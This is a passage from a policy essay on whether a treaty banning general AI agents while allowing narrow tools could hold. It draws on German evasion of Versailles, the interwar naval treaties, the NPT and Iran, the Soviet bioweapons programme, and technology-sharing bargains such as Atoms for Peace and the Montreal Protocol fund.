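Johnson nevertheless thinks Hitler could not have launched his wars without the designs and training from the secret work in Russia. The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* says Germany could not otherwise have built its forces in six years. An article on the website Brewminate counts 22 future Luftwaffe generals who studied, taught or commanded at Lipetsk, and 17 Kama students who later commanded at least a division. Few other German officers had any experience with tanks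 or planes.

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Burns and Urquidi mostly counted men and weapons, and found few. Johnson looks at how quickly Germany could begin mass production once it decided to, and prototypes and instructors matter much more for that. They also help explain how Krupp could deliver tanks in Hitler's first year. But showing that the work in Russia was indispensable would require knowing how long Germany would have taken without it. Germany also had large engineering industries, and its engineers learned by taking foreign weapons apart. The secret work probably saved Germany years on tanks and aircraft, but the claim that rearmament would have been impossible without it goes too far.

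### Why Germany broke the treaty

Germans of most political views resented the treaty, and the general disarmament it had promised never came. Even British officers who monitored Germany sympathized somewhat. In his report on 1931, Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the military attaché in Berlin, wrote that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions" and that keeping them permanently was short-sighted. He thought the breaches so far had been defensive. If resentment was the main cause, better terms should have reduced the cheating.

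Germany did get better terms, but too late to test their effect properly. In December 1932, five powers accepted in principle that it should have equal rights in armaments. Hitler came to power the next month, and in October 1933 Germany left the disarmament conference that was supposed to put equality into practice. The 1935 naval agreement was much more generous than Versailles, but Germany renounced it in April 1939. Hitler's aims went far beyond equality, so his conduct is weak evidence of how an ordinary government would have responded to fairer terms.

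The army's leaders had also wanted more than military equality from the start. Seeckt sent an envoy to Russia in 1919, before anyone could know whether the Allies would disarm. In 1920 the envoy reported that Trotsky's faction would accept Germany's 1914 borders, which would have eliminated Poland. Officers who wanted those borders back would have needed a bigger army than the Allies were likely to allow.

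Germany's elected governments were less determined to rearm. Leading ministers generally knew about the secret work, and some supported it, but Germany built only six of the eight cruisers it was allowed. The historian Berenice Carroll, whose research Burns and Urquidi summarise, finds that overall rearmament did not speed up much after the inspectors left in 1927, although Johnson says that Lipetsk expanded greatly that year. Carroll's reasons include the fear of sanctions, the wish to protect a successful foreign policy, and many Germans' support for disarmament. Money was also short, especially after 1929. The treaty restrained these governments fairly well, even though they disliked it and sometimes broke it.

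The cheating worked partly because the Allies were unwilling to enforce the treaty. Burns and Urquidi conclude from German documents that the inspectors discovered every significant violation, if not every detail, and that ordinary intelligence did about as well after they left. General Milne's British staff report for 1929 listed eight kinds of violation and included an estimate that Germany had trained about 7,000 men beyond the legal limit that year. Marshall-Cornwall found that the army was issuing anti-tank guns with wooden barrels on steel carriages, so that soldiers could fit real barrels within hours. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Origins of World War II* (2022) notes that the basic outlines of the partnership with Russia also leaked to the press at the time, and Johnson said in Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson* that he was surprised by how much people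 had known.

France and Britain could not agree on what to do with this knowledge. In August 1933, France sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament and asked it to check the evidence. The British War Office agreed with 90 per cent of it, but the Foreign Office delayed for months because it feared wrecking the disarmament talks. The Foreign Office also said that much of Britain's own evidence came from secret sources and could not be used as public proof. In January 1934, it warned that taking the matter to the League would cause a direct conflict between Britain and France, and the French apparently gave up.

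Overestimates of German strength may also have discouraged a response. In February 1934, Marshal Pétain told the French government that Germany already had 840,000 trained soldiers, a figure that included Nazi paramilitaries. By every later estimate, the army had fewer than 220,000 men. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, French leaders did not realise how much stronger their own army was. Johnson thinks that Western governments, by contrast, greatly underestimated what German engineers could do.

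Tougher enforcement did not always work. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, in January 1923 because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Germany stopped cooperating with the inspectors, who could do almost no work for nearly two years. Burns and Urquidi date Germany's systematic evasion from the occupation. They think either the British policy of accommodation or the French policy of force might have succeeded if the Allies had applied it consistently.

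### How well the case fits AI

The Versailles weapons bans applied only to Germany, while the victors kept their tanks, aircraft and submarines. A tool-only treaty would also stop the leader from building stronger general agents, so a lagging state would have less reason to feel singled out. But under a cap that let the leader keep agents it had already trained, a lagging state could complain, as Germany did, that others still had what it was forbidden to build. A rollback that made the leader give up those agents would avoid this complaint.

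Germany also signed under the threat of renewed war, and the tanks it built were not dangerous to Germany itself. A lagging state might join an AI treaty partly because it feared losing control of its own AI agents, which would give it a reason to comply that Germany never had. Both differences suggest that the temptation to cheat on an AI treaty would be weaker than it was under Versailles.

Other differences make the AI case look worse. France could occupy the Ruhr without much military risk, but nobody could do anything similar to China, which has nuclear weapons. Germany also needed years of visible factory work to turn its prototypes into an army, which gave the Allies time to react. A state that had secretly trained one general agent could copy it to its legal data centres within days. The equivalent of the years from 1933 to 1935 might be over before other governments agreed on what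 was happening.

The Versailles limit on warship tonnage closely resembles a limit on compute. German designers got more fighting power out of 10,000 tons than the Allies had expected, much as AI researchers keep getting more ability out of the same compute. Unlike the MIRI draft, Versailles had no way to tighten the limit as engineering improved.

Soviet Russia, which had not signed Versailles, helped Germany evade it in return for training and technology. Germany also used companies in the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Spain, whose governments were not trying to overturn the peace. An AI treaty that banned general agents only on each member's own territory would leave a similar gap. Developers could use it without sending staff abroad, because engineers can use a foreign data centre over the internet. But advanced chips are much harder to obtain than an airfield, so few countries could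 offer this help on a large scale.

Preserved expertise would be an even greater problem under a tool-only treaty. Germany had to hide much of its training, and it still had far too few staff officers when Hitler expanded the army. A lagging state would not need a secret training base like Lipetsk, because its engineers could maintain most of the necessary skills through legal work on tools.

The Allies' inaction depended less on the technology than the rest of this history did. A government that learned of a covert AI project from a spy might be as reluctant as Britain was to reveal its evidence, and its allies might be just as unwilling to risk other negotiations over it. An official inspection body could help by producing evidence that governments can use in public, which the Allies lacked after 1927. Governments would still need to agree in advance on what to do with that evidence. The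 United States and China have not agreed on this even for their new alert channel.

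## Do states usually leave or cheat on unequal arms treaties?

Germany evaded its weapons bans almost from the start, but most states under unequal arms treaties have complied better. Japan accepted a smaller navy than its rivals in 1922, kept roughly to its limits for more than a decade, and then withdrew legally by giving notice. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised never to get them, under a treaty that lets five others keep theirs, and only a few have secretly broken that promise. The Soviet Union secretly broke a ban on biological weapons even though it applied equally to everyone.

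### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap many ships and build almost no new battleships for ten years. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), and Japan could keep 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could keep 175,000 tons each. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

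Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60 because its planners thought that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would have to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of the Japanese one if Japan had 70 per cent, and 1.67 times if it had 60, so officers who believed in this rule thought the difference could decide a war.

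The government signed anyway. The navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, believed that without a treaty the United States would outbuild Japan by an even wider margin. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so the US negotiators knew Japan would settle for 60 per cent.

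Katō Tomosaburō compared the treaty with the arms race that would otherwise continue. His naval adviser, Katō Kanji (no relation), compared it with what Japan would need to win a war and found it intolerable. Their disagreement split the navy into a Treaty Faction and a Fleet Faction.

Competition then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on numbers, and the major navies began building ships of almost exactly that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. The London Naval Treaty limited total cruiser tonnage in 1930. Japan was allowed about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. Across these types, Japan's total was 69.75 per cent of the American total.

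According to the defection argument, the leader should stay ahead in whatever a treaty permits. In this case Japan, the weaker state, gained ground because it built close to its limits while Congress funded far fewer ships than the treaties allowed the United States. Japan also cheated a little by building several cruisers that weighed well over their declared tonnage.

Japan left even though the London terms were close to what the navy had originally wanted. The Fleet Faction objected to the terms on heavy cruisers, but it was angrier that civilian ministers had overruled the naval staff. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in November 1930, and he died the next year. Naval officers killed another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932. The navy minister then forced leading members of the Treaty Faction to retire. In 1934 Japan demanded equal limits, which Britain and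 the United States refused, and on 29 December it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936.

By then, Japanese designers were working on the *Yamato* class, battleships of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The Japanese navy could not match the Americans in numbers and hoped to compensate with individually superior ships. It expected the United States to take years to respond, partly because ships that large could not pass through the Panama Canal. This is probably the closest historical match to a lagging state that sees a banned weapon as its way to regain parity.

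Japan's plan failed because the end of the treaty also freed the United States to build, and Japan could not keep up in an unlimited race, as Katō Tomosaburō had predicted. In 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to have about 70 per cent of American strength at the end of that year, but only about 30 per cent by 1944. That forecast was one reason Japan attacked when it did.

### Five nuclear powers and everyone else

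The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is more openly unequal than the naval treaties. It recognises five nuclear states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and permanently bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* calls this an "inherent disparity", because a country that had not tested a weapon before 1967 can never legally have one. In return, the nuclear states promised to move credibly towards disarmament, as H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015) explains, and to help other members with peaceful nuclear technology.

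More than 190 states have joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are the only United Nations members that never have. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts one withdrawal in 50 years, by North Korea, and notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

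North Korea came close to being an exception. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992, and it had probably separated some plutonium by then. Inspectors' samples did not match its declaration. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect, and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States. That deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, so it had done much of the preparation while still a member.

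Other members cheated without leaving the treaty. Iraq joined in 1969 and secretly tried several ways of enriching uranium in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. Outsiders learned the programme's size only after the 1991 Gulf War. Libya joined in 1975 and later bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network. It was still far from having a weapon when it gave up the programme in December 2003. Syria built a secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.

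About five of the nearly 190 non-nuclear members have cheated seriously, which is a very low rate, but most of them could not have built a bomb anyway. Fuhrmann's count of states with nuclear latency gives a better comparison. It includes 33 countries that have at some point been able to make fissile material. Excluding the five recognised nuclear states leaves 28, of which five built a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons, and North Korea left. The other 23 stopped short of a bomb, although a few, such as Iraq, did so only because they were forced to.

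### Iran in late 2026

Iran still belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but does not allow most of the inspections that membership requires. It kept to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal until 2019, a year after the United States left it. In *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, Perkovich (2026) argues that the American withdrawal "cracked the brittle foundation" of the whole system. A powerful state can therefore also damage a treaty by abandoning a side agreement that gives a weaker state a reason to comply.

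In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, found that Iran had failed to give credible explanations under its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, according to Policy Magazine's *The Future of Iran’s Nuclear Program*, and the United States joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June on ending the war, but the 60 days allowed for a final agreement passed without one.

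Since the 2025 strikes, inspectors have visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. They have lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA would normally check every month. The material is a short technical step from weapons grade and could be enough for about ten bombs. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant near Isfahan that Iran declared just before the attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported on 19 November that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had accused Iran of "stonewalling".

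Iran has told the IAEA that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is threatening further attacks, and it wants assurances that nobody will misuse information about its nuclear programme. This may partly be an excuse, but the concern is plausible. Responsible Statecraft points out that inspectors' findings on which sites and materials survived could help Israel and the United States choose targets.

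Iran has not left the treaty. On 23 November its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said Iran remained a member and nobody had told the ministry of a decision to leave, although leaving was under discussion (Vesti.az's *Багаи*). The chairman of the parliament's national security committee said the same day that lawmakers could quickly pass an exit law once the leadership decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, has said Iran might withdraw if the attacks resume.

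The treaty lets members leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten their supreme interests, and a war would probably qualify. But remaining a member without inspections may suit Iran better for now. It can use the threat of leaving to bargain, it avoids giving its enemies another reason to attack, and nobody can check what it is doing with the uranium. Because Iran has not left, a count of treaty withdrawals would miss its case.

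### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons for every member. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, yet in the 1970s greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug organisation. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

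In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992.

Many Soviet officials thought the United States was cheating. Richard Nixon had announced in 1969 that the country would give up biological weapons, but they assumed it had only hidden them. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he believed this until he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in 1991. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI may have encouraged the belief by feeding false information to Soviet intelligence. The convention had no inspectors who might have corrected this belief.

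Mistaken suspicion probably explains only part of the Soviet programme. People whose careers depended on it had a motive to believe that the United States had one too, and their superiors rarely had reason to question that belief. Soviet biology had also fallen behind in genetics after decades of political interference. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, won funding for modern molecular biology partly by telling Soviet leaders how it could be used in weapons. The banned programme was therefore partly a way to catch up in a field that remained legal under the convention.

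The Soviet Union already had roughly as many nuclear weapons as the United States, though, so it was not trying to escape military inferiority. The convention also made cheating fairly easy. It allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, so a secret weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. A tool-only treaty would have a similar weakness if inspectors could not tell what a data centre was training.

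### Would members have complied anyway?

States choose which treaties to join, so a good record of compliance may be weak evidence that a treaty restrains anybody. Suppose 90 out of 100 countries don't want nuclear weapons and the other ten badly want them. If the 90 sign a ban and the ten stay out, no member will build a bomb and every non-member that can build one will. The treaty will look perfectly effective even though it hasn't changed anyone's behaviour.

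Brazil shows that a state can refrain from building nuclear weapons without being in the NPT. It stayed out until 1998 and secretly worked on enrichment, but it never built a weapon. Its navy minister in the early 1980s said that building one would be stupid because "We have no threats" (quoted in Debs and Monteiro 2016, *Nuclear Politics*). If Brazil had joined in 1970, someone simply counting the members that never built a weapon would have credited the treaty with Brazil's restraint.

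Fuhrmann and fellow political scientist Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this problem in a 2016 study. They used the other treaties each state had joined to estimate its general willingness to make such commitments, then accounted for that willingness when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty itself was part of the reason.

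According to CSIS, inspections and shared information may reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing and make cheating riskier. CSIS says treaty membership may also change domestic politics, for example by helping officials who oppose a weapons programme.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's correction is imperfect, because a government's willingness to sign treaties on other subjects is only a rough guide to how much it wants a bomb. Earlier studies also disagree about the treaty's effect, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* asks whether statistics can settle the matter. Nearly every country is now a member, so researchers have few non-members to compare them with. India, Pakistan and Israel had bitter rivalries that could have led them to build weapons under any treaty. The evidence favours some effect, but its size is uncertain.

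The selection effect might be weaker for a tool-only treaty. The treaty would be nearly useless without the United States and China, so its supporters would press both to join, including the less enthusiastic one. A government that joins under pressure is less likely to have planned to comply anyway. It could comply less well than the typical NPT member, even if the treaty restrained it more than the NPT restrains that member.

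### Great powers as enforcers

The NPT may also owe its record to pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed on little else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two common accounts of the treaty, as a grand bargain that most states accept willingly and as a cartel through which the strongest states deny nuclear weapons to everyone else.

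Coe and Vaynman's theory requires both voluntary compliance and coercion. Some states want a bomb enough to reject any bargain the superpowers would be willing to offer, so the superpowers have to coerce them. Coercion works only if the superpowers cooperate, since a state under pressure from one could otherwise turn to the other for protection. It also takes substantial resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply without being forced. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' cooperation to their early experience of nuclear weapons disrupting their own alliances. France, for example, left NATO's military command six years after its first nuclear test.

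Coe and Vaynman document this collusion in the negotiation and enforcement of the treaty. They assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and found support for their predictions. In 1977, for instance, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and the United States then pressured South Africa. The United States also pushed its own allies South Korea and Taiwan to stop suspicious work.

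They conclude that the system has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, by more than earlier studies had found. One possible reason for the difference is that the superpowers also pressured states that had not joined. Comparing members with non-members would miss that part of the effect.

This cooperation has not entirely disappeared. Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026) reports that Trump said he had talked with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen about keeping nuclear weapons from Iran. When reporters asked Baghaei whether Iran would need Russian and Chinese consent to change its nuclear policy, he said Iran would consult them but decide for itself.

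The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, so they could probably enforce a tool-only treaty against third countries in much the same way, but enforcing it against each other would be a different problem. The NPT's two main enforcers kept their own weapons while coercing weaker states, whereas China would be both an enforcer of a tool-only treaty and the lagging state with the best chance of cheating on it. Coe and Vaynman's findings are therefore encouraging about smaller states but don't help much in predicting what China would do.

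### Why some states stayed and others did not

Japan left the naval treaties after little more than a decade but has belonged to the NPT for fifty years, even though it could build a bomb fairly quickly. The most important difference is probably its alliance with the United States. At the Washington conference, Japan gave up its alliance with Britain, which had protected it since 1902, in exchange for a vague promise that four powers would consult one another. By 1934 it was isolated and expected conflict with both of its main naval rivals.

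Debs and Monteiro argue that a state wants nuclear weapons when it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally. They argue that it can get them only if its own forces or an ally's protection can deter attacks until the weapons programme succeeds. Few states meet both conditions. North Korea lost most of its Soviet support around 1990, but its artillery could devastate Seoul, which made an attack on its reactor very risky. Iraq, Libya and Iran also felt threatened, but were much less able to protect their programmes.

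| State and treaty | Threat and protection | What it hoped to gain from the banned weapon | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, naval treaties | Rivalry with the United States; no ally | Superior ships to offset smaller numbers | Mostly complied, then left legally |
| Japan, NPT | Nuclear-armed neighbours; American alliance | Little that the alliance did not already provide | Stayed |
| North Korea, NPT | Much stronger enemies; weakening allies | A way to deter them | Cheated, then left |
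| Libya, NPT | American hostility and sanctions; no strong ally | Deterrence and prestige, with little chance of success | Cheated, then gave up |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | American rivalry; its own nuclear weapons | An answer to a suspected American programme | Cheated for nearly two decades |

Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, finds that alliances do less to prevent nuclear proliferation than many people assume, and that it is easier to stop an ally from starting a nuclear programme than to end one already under way. Promises of protection are more believable when the protector stations troops nearby. Once an ally has started a programme, its dependence on the United States for trade or technology does more to stop it than threats do. The same could apply to AI, because an ally that rents American data centres or buys American chips would have a lot to lose by cheating.

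The United States will not offer China an alliance like Japan's, and nobody could safely bomb its data centres, so China easily meets Debs and Monteiro's second condition. Whether it meets the first depends on how threatened it would feel under the treaty. Its nuclear weapons should make it easier to accept having worse AI tools, much as an ally does for Japan, although the Soviet case shows that a nuclear power may still cheat if it thinks its rival is cheating.

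The NPT is a demanding test of the argument that lagging states will defect, because a few nuclear weapons can protect a weak state from a much stronger one. Most states that could have built them still did not. But nuclear weapons are expensive, earn nothing and are useful mainly for deterrence. A general AI agent could also write software, design medicines and run factories, so even a state that felt safe might want one.

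## Can sharing technology keep lagging states inside the treaty?

A leading state could make a tool-only treaty more attractive by sharing its permitted tools, or what they produce, with states that gave up general agents. A lagging state would then get some of what it had hoped to gain from a banned agent, and would have something to lose by cheating. But the shared technology could also help it build the agent in secret. Governments have struggled with the same problem in nuclear energy since 1946.

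### Nuclear bargains, 1946 to 1974

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a March 1946 American government report, which found that atomic weapons relied on "the same industry and same technology" that people needed to raise their standard of living. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry and develop its peaceful uses. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

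The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan in December, and the plan never took effect. The plan would have required the lagging state to stop while the leader still had a monopoly, in return for benefits that might come later. But a fairer sequence might not have persuaded Stalin, who had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949.

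In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered benefits sooner and demanded much less. He proposed that nuclear states contribute material and expertise to an international agency, which became the IAEA, for other countries to use peacefully. The United States then helped dozens of governments build research reactors and train scientists. Dodge and Hochberg consider this a discouraging precedent for AI because some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes.

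The Non-Proliferation Treaty made sharing technology part of the bargain. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchange equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. But peaceful technology can include enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. As Miller notes, a government that wants the material for a bomb can therefore cite the treaty to defend its programme, as Iran has done. A tool-only treaty that promised access to "peaceful AI" would have to specify whether that included coding tools and chips.

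India had already used nuclear technology supplied for peaceful purposes to make an explosive device. In the 1950s, Canada agreed to supply a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only peacefully, but the agreement gave nobody a right to inspect it. Indian engineers separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel in their own plant and exploded a device in May 1974, which the Indian government called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries began to agree on stricter rules in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

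### Does peaceful help spread the bomb?

India might have been an exception. To find out, *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) compared more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000, with the record of weapons programmes. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists. After adding case studies of India and Pakistan, Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

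Part of this link may exist because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. The type of help could also matter more than the amount. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Kroenig had earlier studied a much smaller set of transfers in *Importing the Bomb*, covering only sensitive technology such as enrichment and reprocessing, and found that they were an important cause of proliferation.

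Miller counted power reactors instead of agreements. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries. That seems to support Fuhrmann, but the rates imply only about 15 new programmes, four of them in countries with reactors. When Miller counted only running reactors, the difference reversed, to 0.17 per cent for countries with reactors and 0.25 per cent for the rest. After accounting for wealth and industry, countries with reactors running or under construction had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Countries with an industrial base had about seven times the odds of those without one. Miller concedes that any effect is hard to detect with so few cases.

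Miller suggests that nuclear power stations might not lead to bombs because they attract inspectors and spies, and because they make a country depend on foreign suppliers that could punish it. In 2017, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Since 1978, the United States has also required its customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those it did not supply. A government that wants to avoid attention may do better without a power programme, as Israel and North Korea did.

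These findings conflict less than they seem to. Miller left out research reactors, and India's plutonium came from one. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. They could have gained trained scientists without depending on foreign fuel. Help therefore seems most dangerous when it gives a state skills and equipment it can use alone, and least dangerous when the state needs its supplier every year.

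Sharing technology can also persuade states to join a treaty. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) used case studies to argue that offers of nuclear technology persuaded governments to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that recent research had underestimated this benefit. The United States exported reactors, but in the 1970s it blocked or restricted planned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

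### A fund without a dual-use problem

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India stayed out at first because they expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for expensive substitutes. In 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund in which rich countries would cover the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply and half the seats on the fund's executive committee, so the donors could not decide alone how to spend the money.

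Learning to make refrigerators without CFCs brings a factory no closer to a weapon or any other advantage the treaty forbids, so donors could share the technology without worrying about other uses. Some cheating still occurred. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some manufacturers of insulating foam had kept using it because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities acted and emissions fell again. A government that wanted parity with a rival would be harder to satisfy than these companies, which were trying to save money.

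Compensation would also cost more in AI. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, put the market for CFCs at about $10 billion when the protocol began and compared it with Nvidia's stock market value, $4 trillion in August 2025. A share price reflects many years of expected profits, so this comparison exaggerates the difference. Scher guessed that the AI industry was roughly 30 times larger. Lagging states would also get a poorer substitute, because the new refrigerants did nearly everything CFCs had done, while a narrow tool does only a small part of what a general agent could do.

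### What the AI proposals would share

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish between sharing the means of developing AI (chips, data, training methods and skilled people), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money AI earns. They think a credible promise of benefits could discourage a state from racing, because losing the race would leave it less badly off. Access could also depend on accepting safety rules, and they cite a proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe for an American offer modelled on Atoms for Peace. But they also warn that sharing technology that narrows the gap could tempt a state into a race it would otherwise have thought hopeless.

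Most of this research is about poorer countries. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI's present course could exclude billions of people, especially outside the rich world. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In many poor countries, sharing would have to begin with basic access. Dennis and colleagues point out that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and that in January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries.

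Few of these countries could build a general agent, but their membership would still matter because they could rent data centres or resell chips to a covert project.

China presents itself as both a recipient and a donor. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, together with China's global action plan. Dodge and Hochberg regard the organisation as a way for Beijing to write the rules and obtain technology. It could also give poorer countries an alternative to American technology. The United States has promised $100 million to help developing countries use AI, according to Dennis and colleagues. If the two powers compete to supply these countries, one that loses access to American tools for breaking the treaty could turn to China. The threat of losing access would therefore work only if both powers agreed to cut off any country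 that broke the treaty.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would go much further and bring the United States and China close to equality, but this would also make China a stronger competitor if the deal collapsed. Dennis and colleagues think a dominant United States might make its rivals a more limited offer, to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests.

A treaty could also offer access to chips in return for inspection. In Scher's version of the MIRI plan, countries would put their AI chips in sites that an international agency could monitor, and could keep using them for permitted work. The leading state could add an incentive by selling more chips to any state that kept them there.

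### Outputs, hosted access, weights and chips

The table compares these offers by whether they would narrow the gap with the leader, whether the leader could take them back, and whether they would help a covert project.

| What the leader shares | Narrows the gap? | Can the leader withdraw it? | Speeds a covert project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, such as medicines or money | In living standards more than in ability | Only future deliveries | Hardly, although money can buy chips |
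| Hosted access to a tool | Yes, while access lasts | Yes, within minutes | Somewhat, if the tool helps with AI research |
| A tool's weights | Yes, until they become outdated | No, except for updates | Yes, if the tool helps with AI research |
| Chips on the state's own territory | Yes, in many fields at once | Only future supplies and repairs | Yes, unless inspectors can see their use |

Outputs are the safest thing to share, and rivals already share some of them. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives China data on objects in orbit to help prevent satellite collisions, because a collision would harm both countries. But a country that receives a new medicine does not learn how to design the next one, so the medicine may improve its people's health without helping its government catch up.

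With hosted access, the leader runs the tool in its own data centre and foreign users send it requests. Like the supply of reactor fuel, this makes the user dependent on the supplier and lets the supplier see much of what the user is doing. A lagging state would hesitate to send its military plans or the flaws in its software to a rival's computers, so hosted access would help it least in the fields where it felt most threatened. The lagging state could also try to copy the tool by distillation.

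A state that had downloaded a tool's weights, the files produced by training, could use the tool in private and adapt it. A state that doubts the leader's promises would therefore find weights much more reassuring than hosted access. But the leader could not take back the weights to punish cheating, though it could withhold later versions.

Sharing chips would do the most to help lagging states reach parity because a country can use them for almost any tool, but it would also help a covert project the most.

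One possible safeguard is to slow the connections between small groups of chips. Scher explains that groups of chips need to exchange far more data for large training runs than for running a finished model. A single group of 64 H100s would take about 15 months to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and about 125 years to reach 10^26. Scher cautions that this safeguard could fail if researchers found better ways to train across slow connections. It also would not stop a state from running many copies of an agent it had trained elsewhere.

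### A drug-discovery tool and a coding tool

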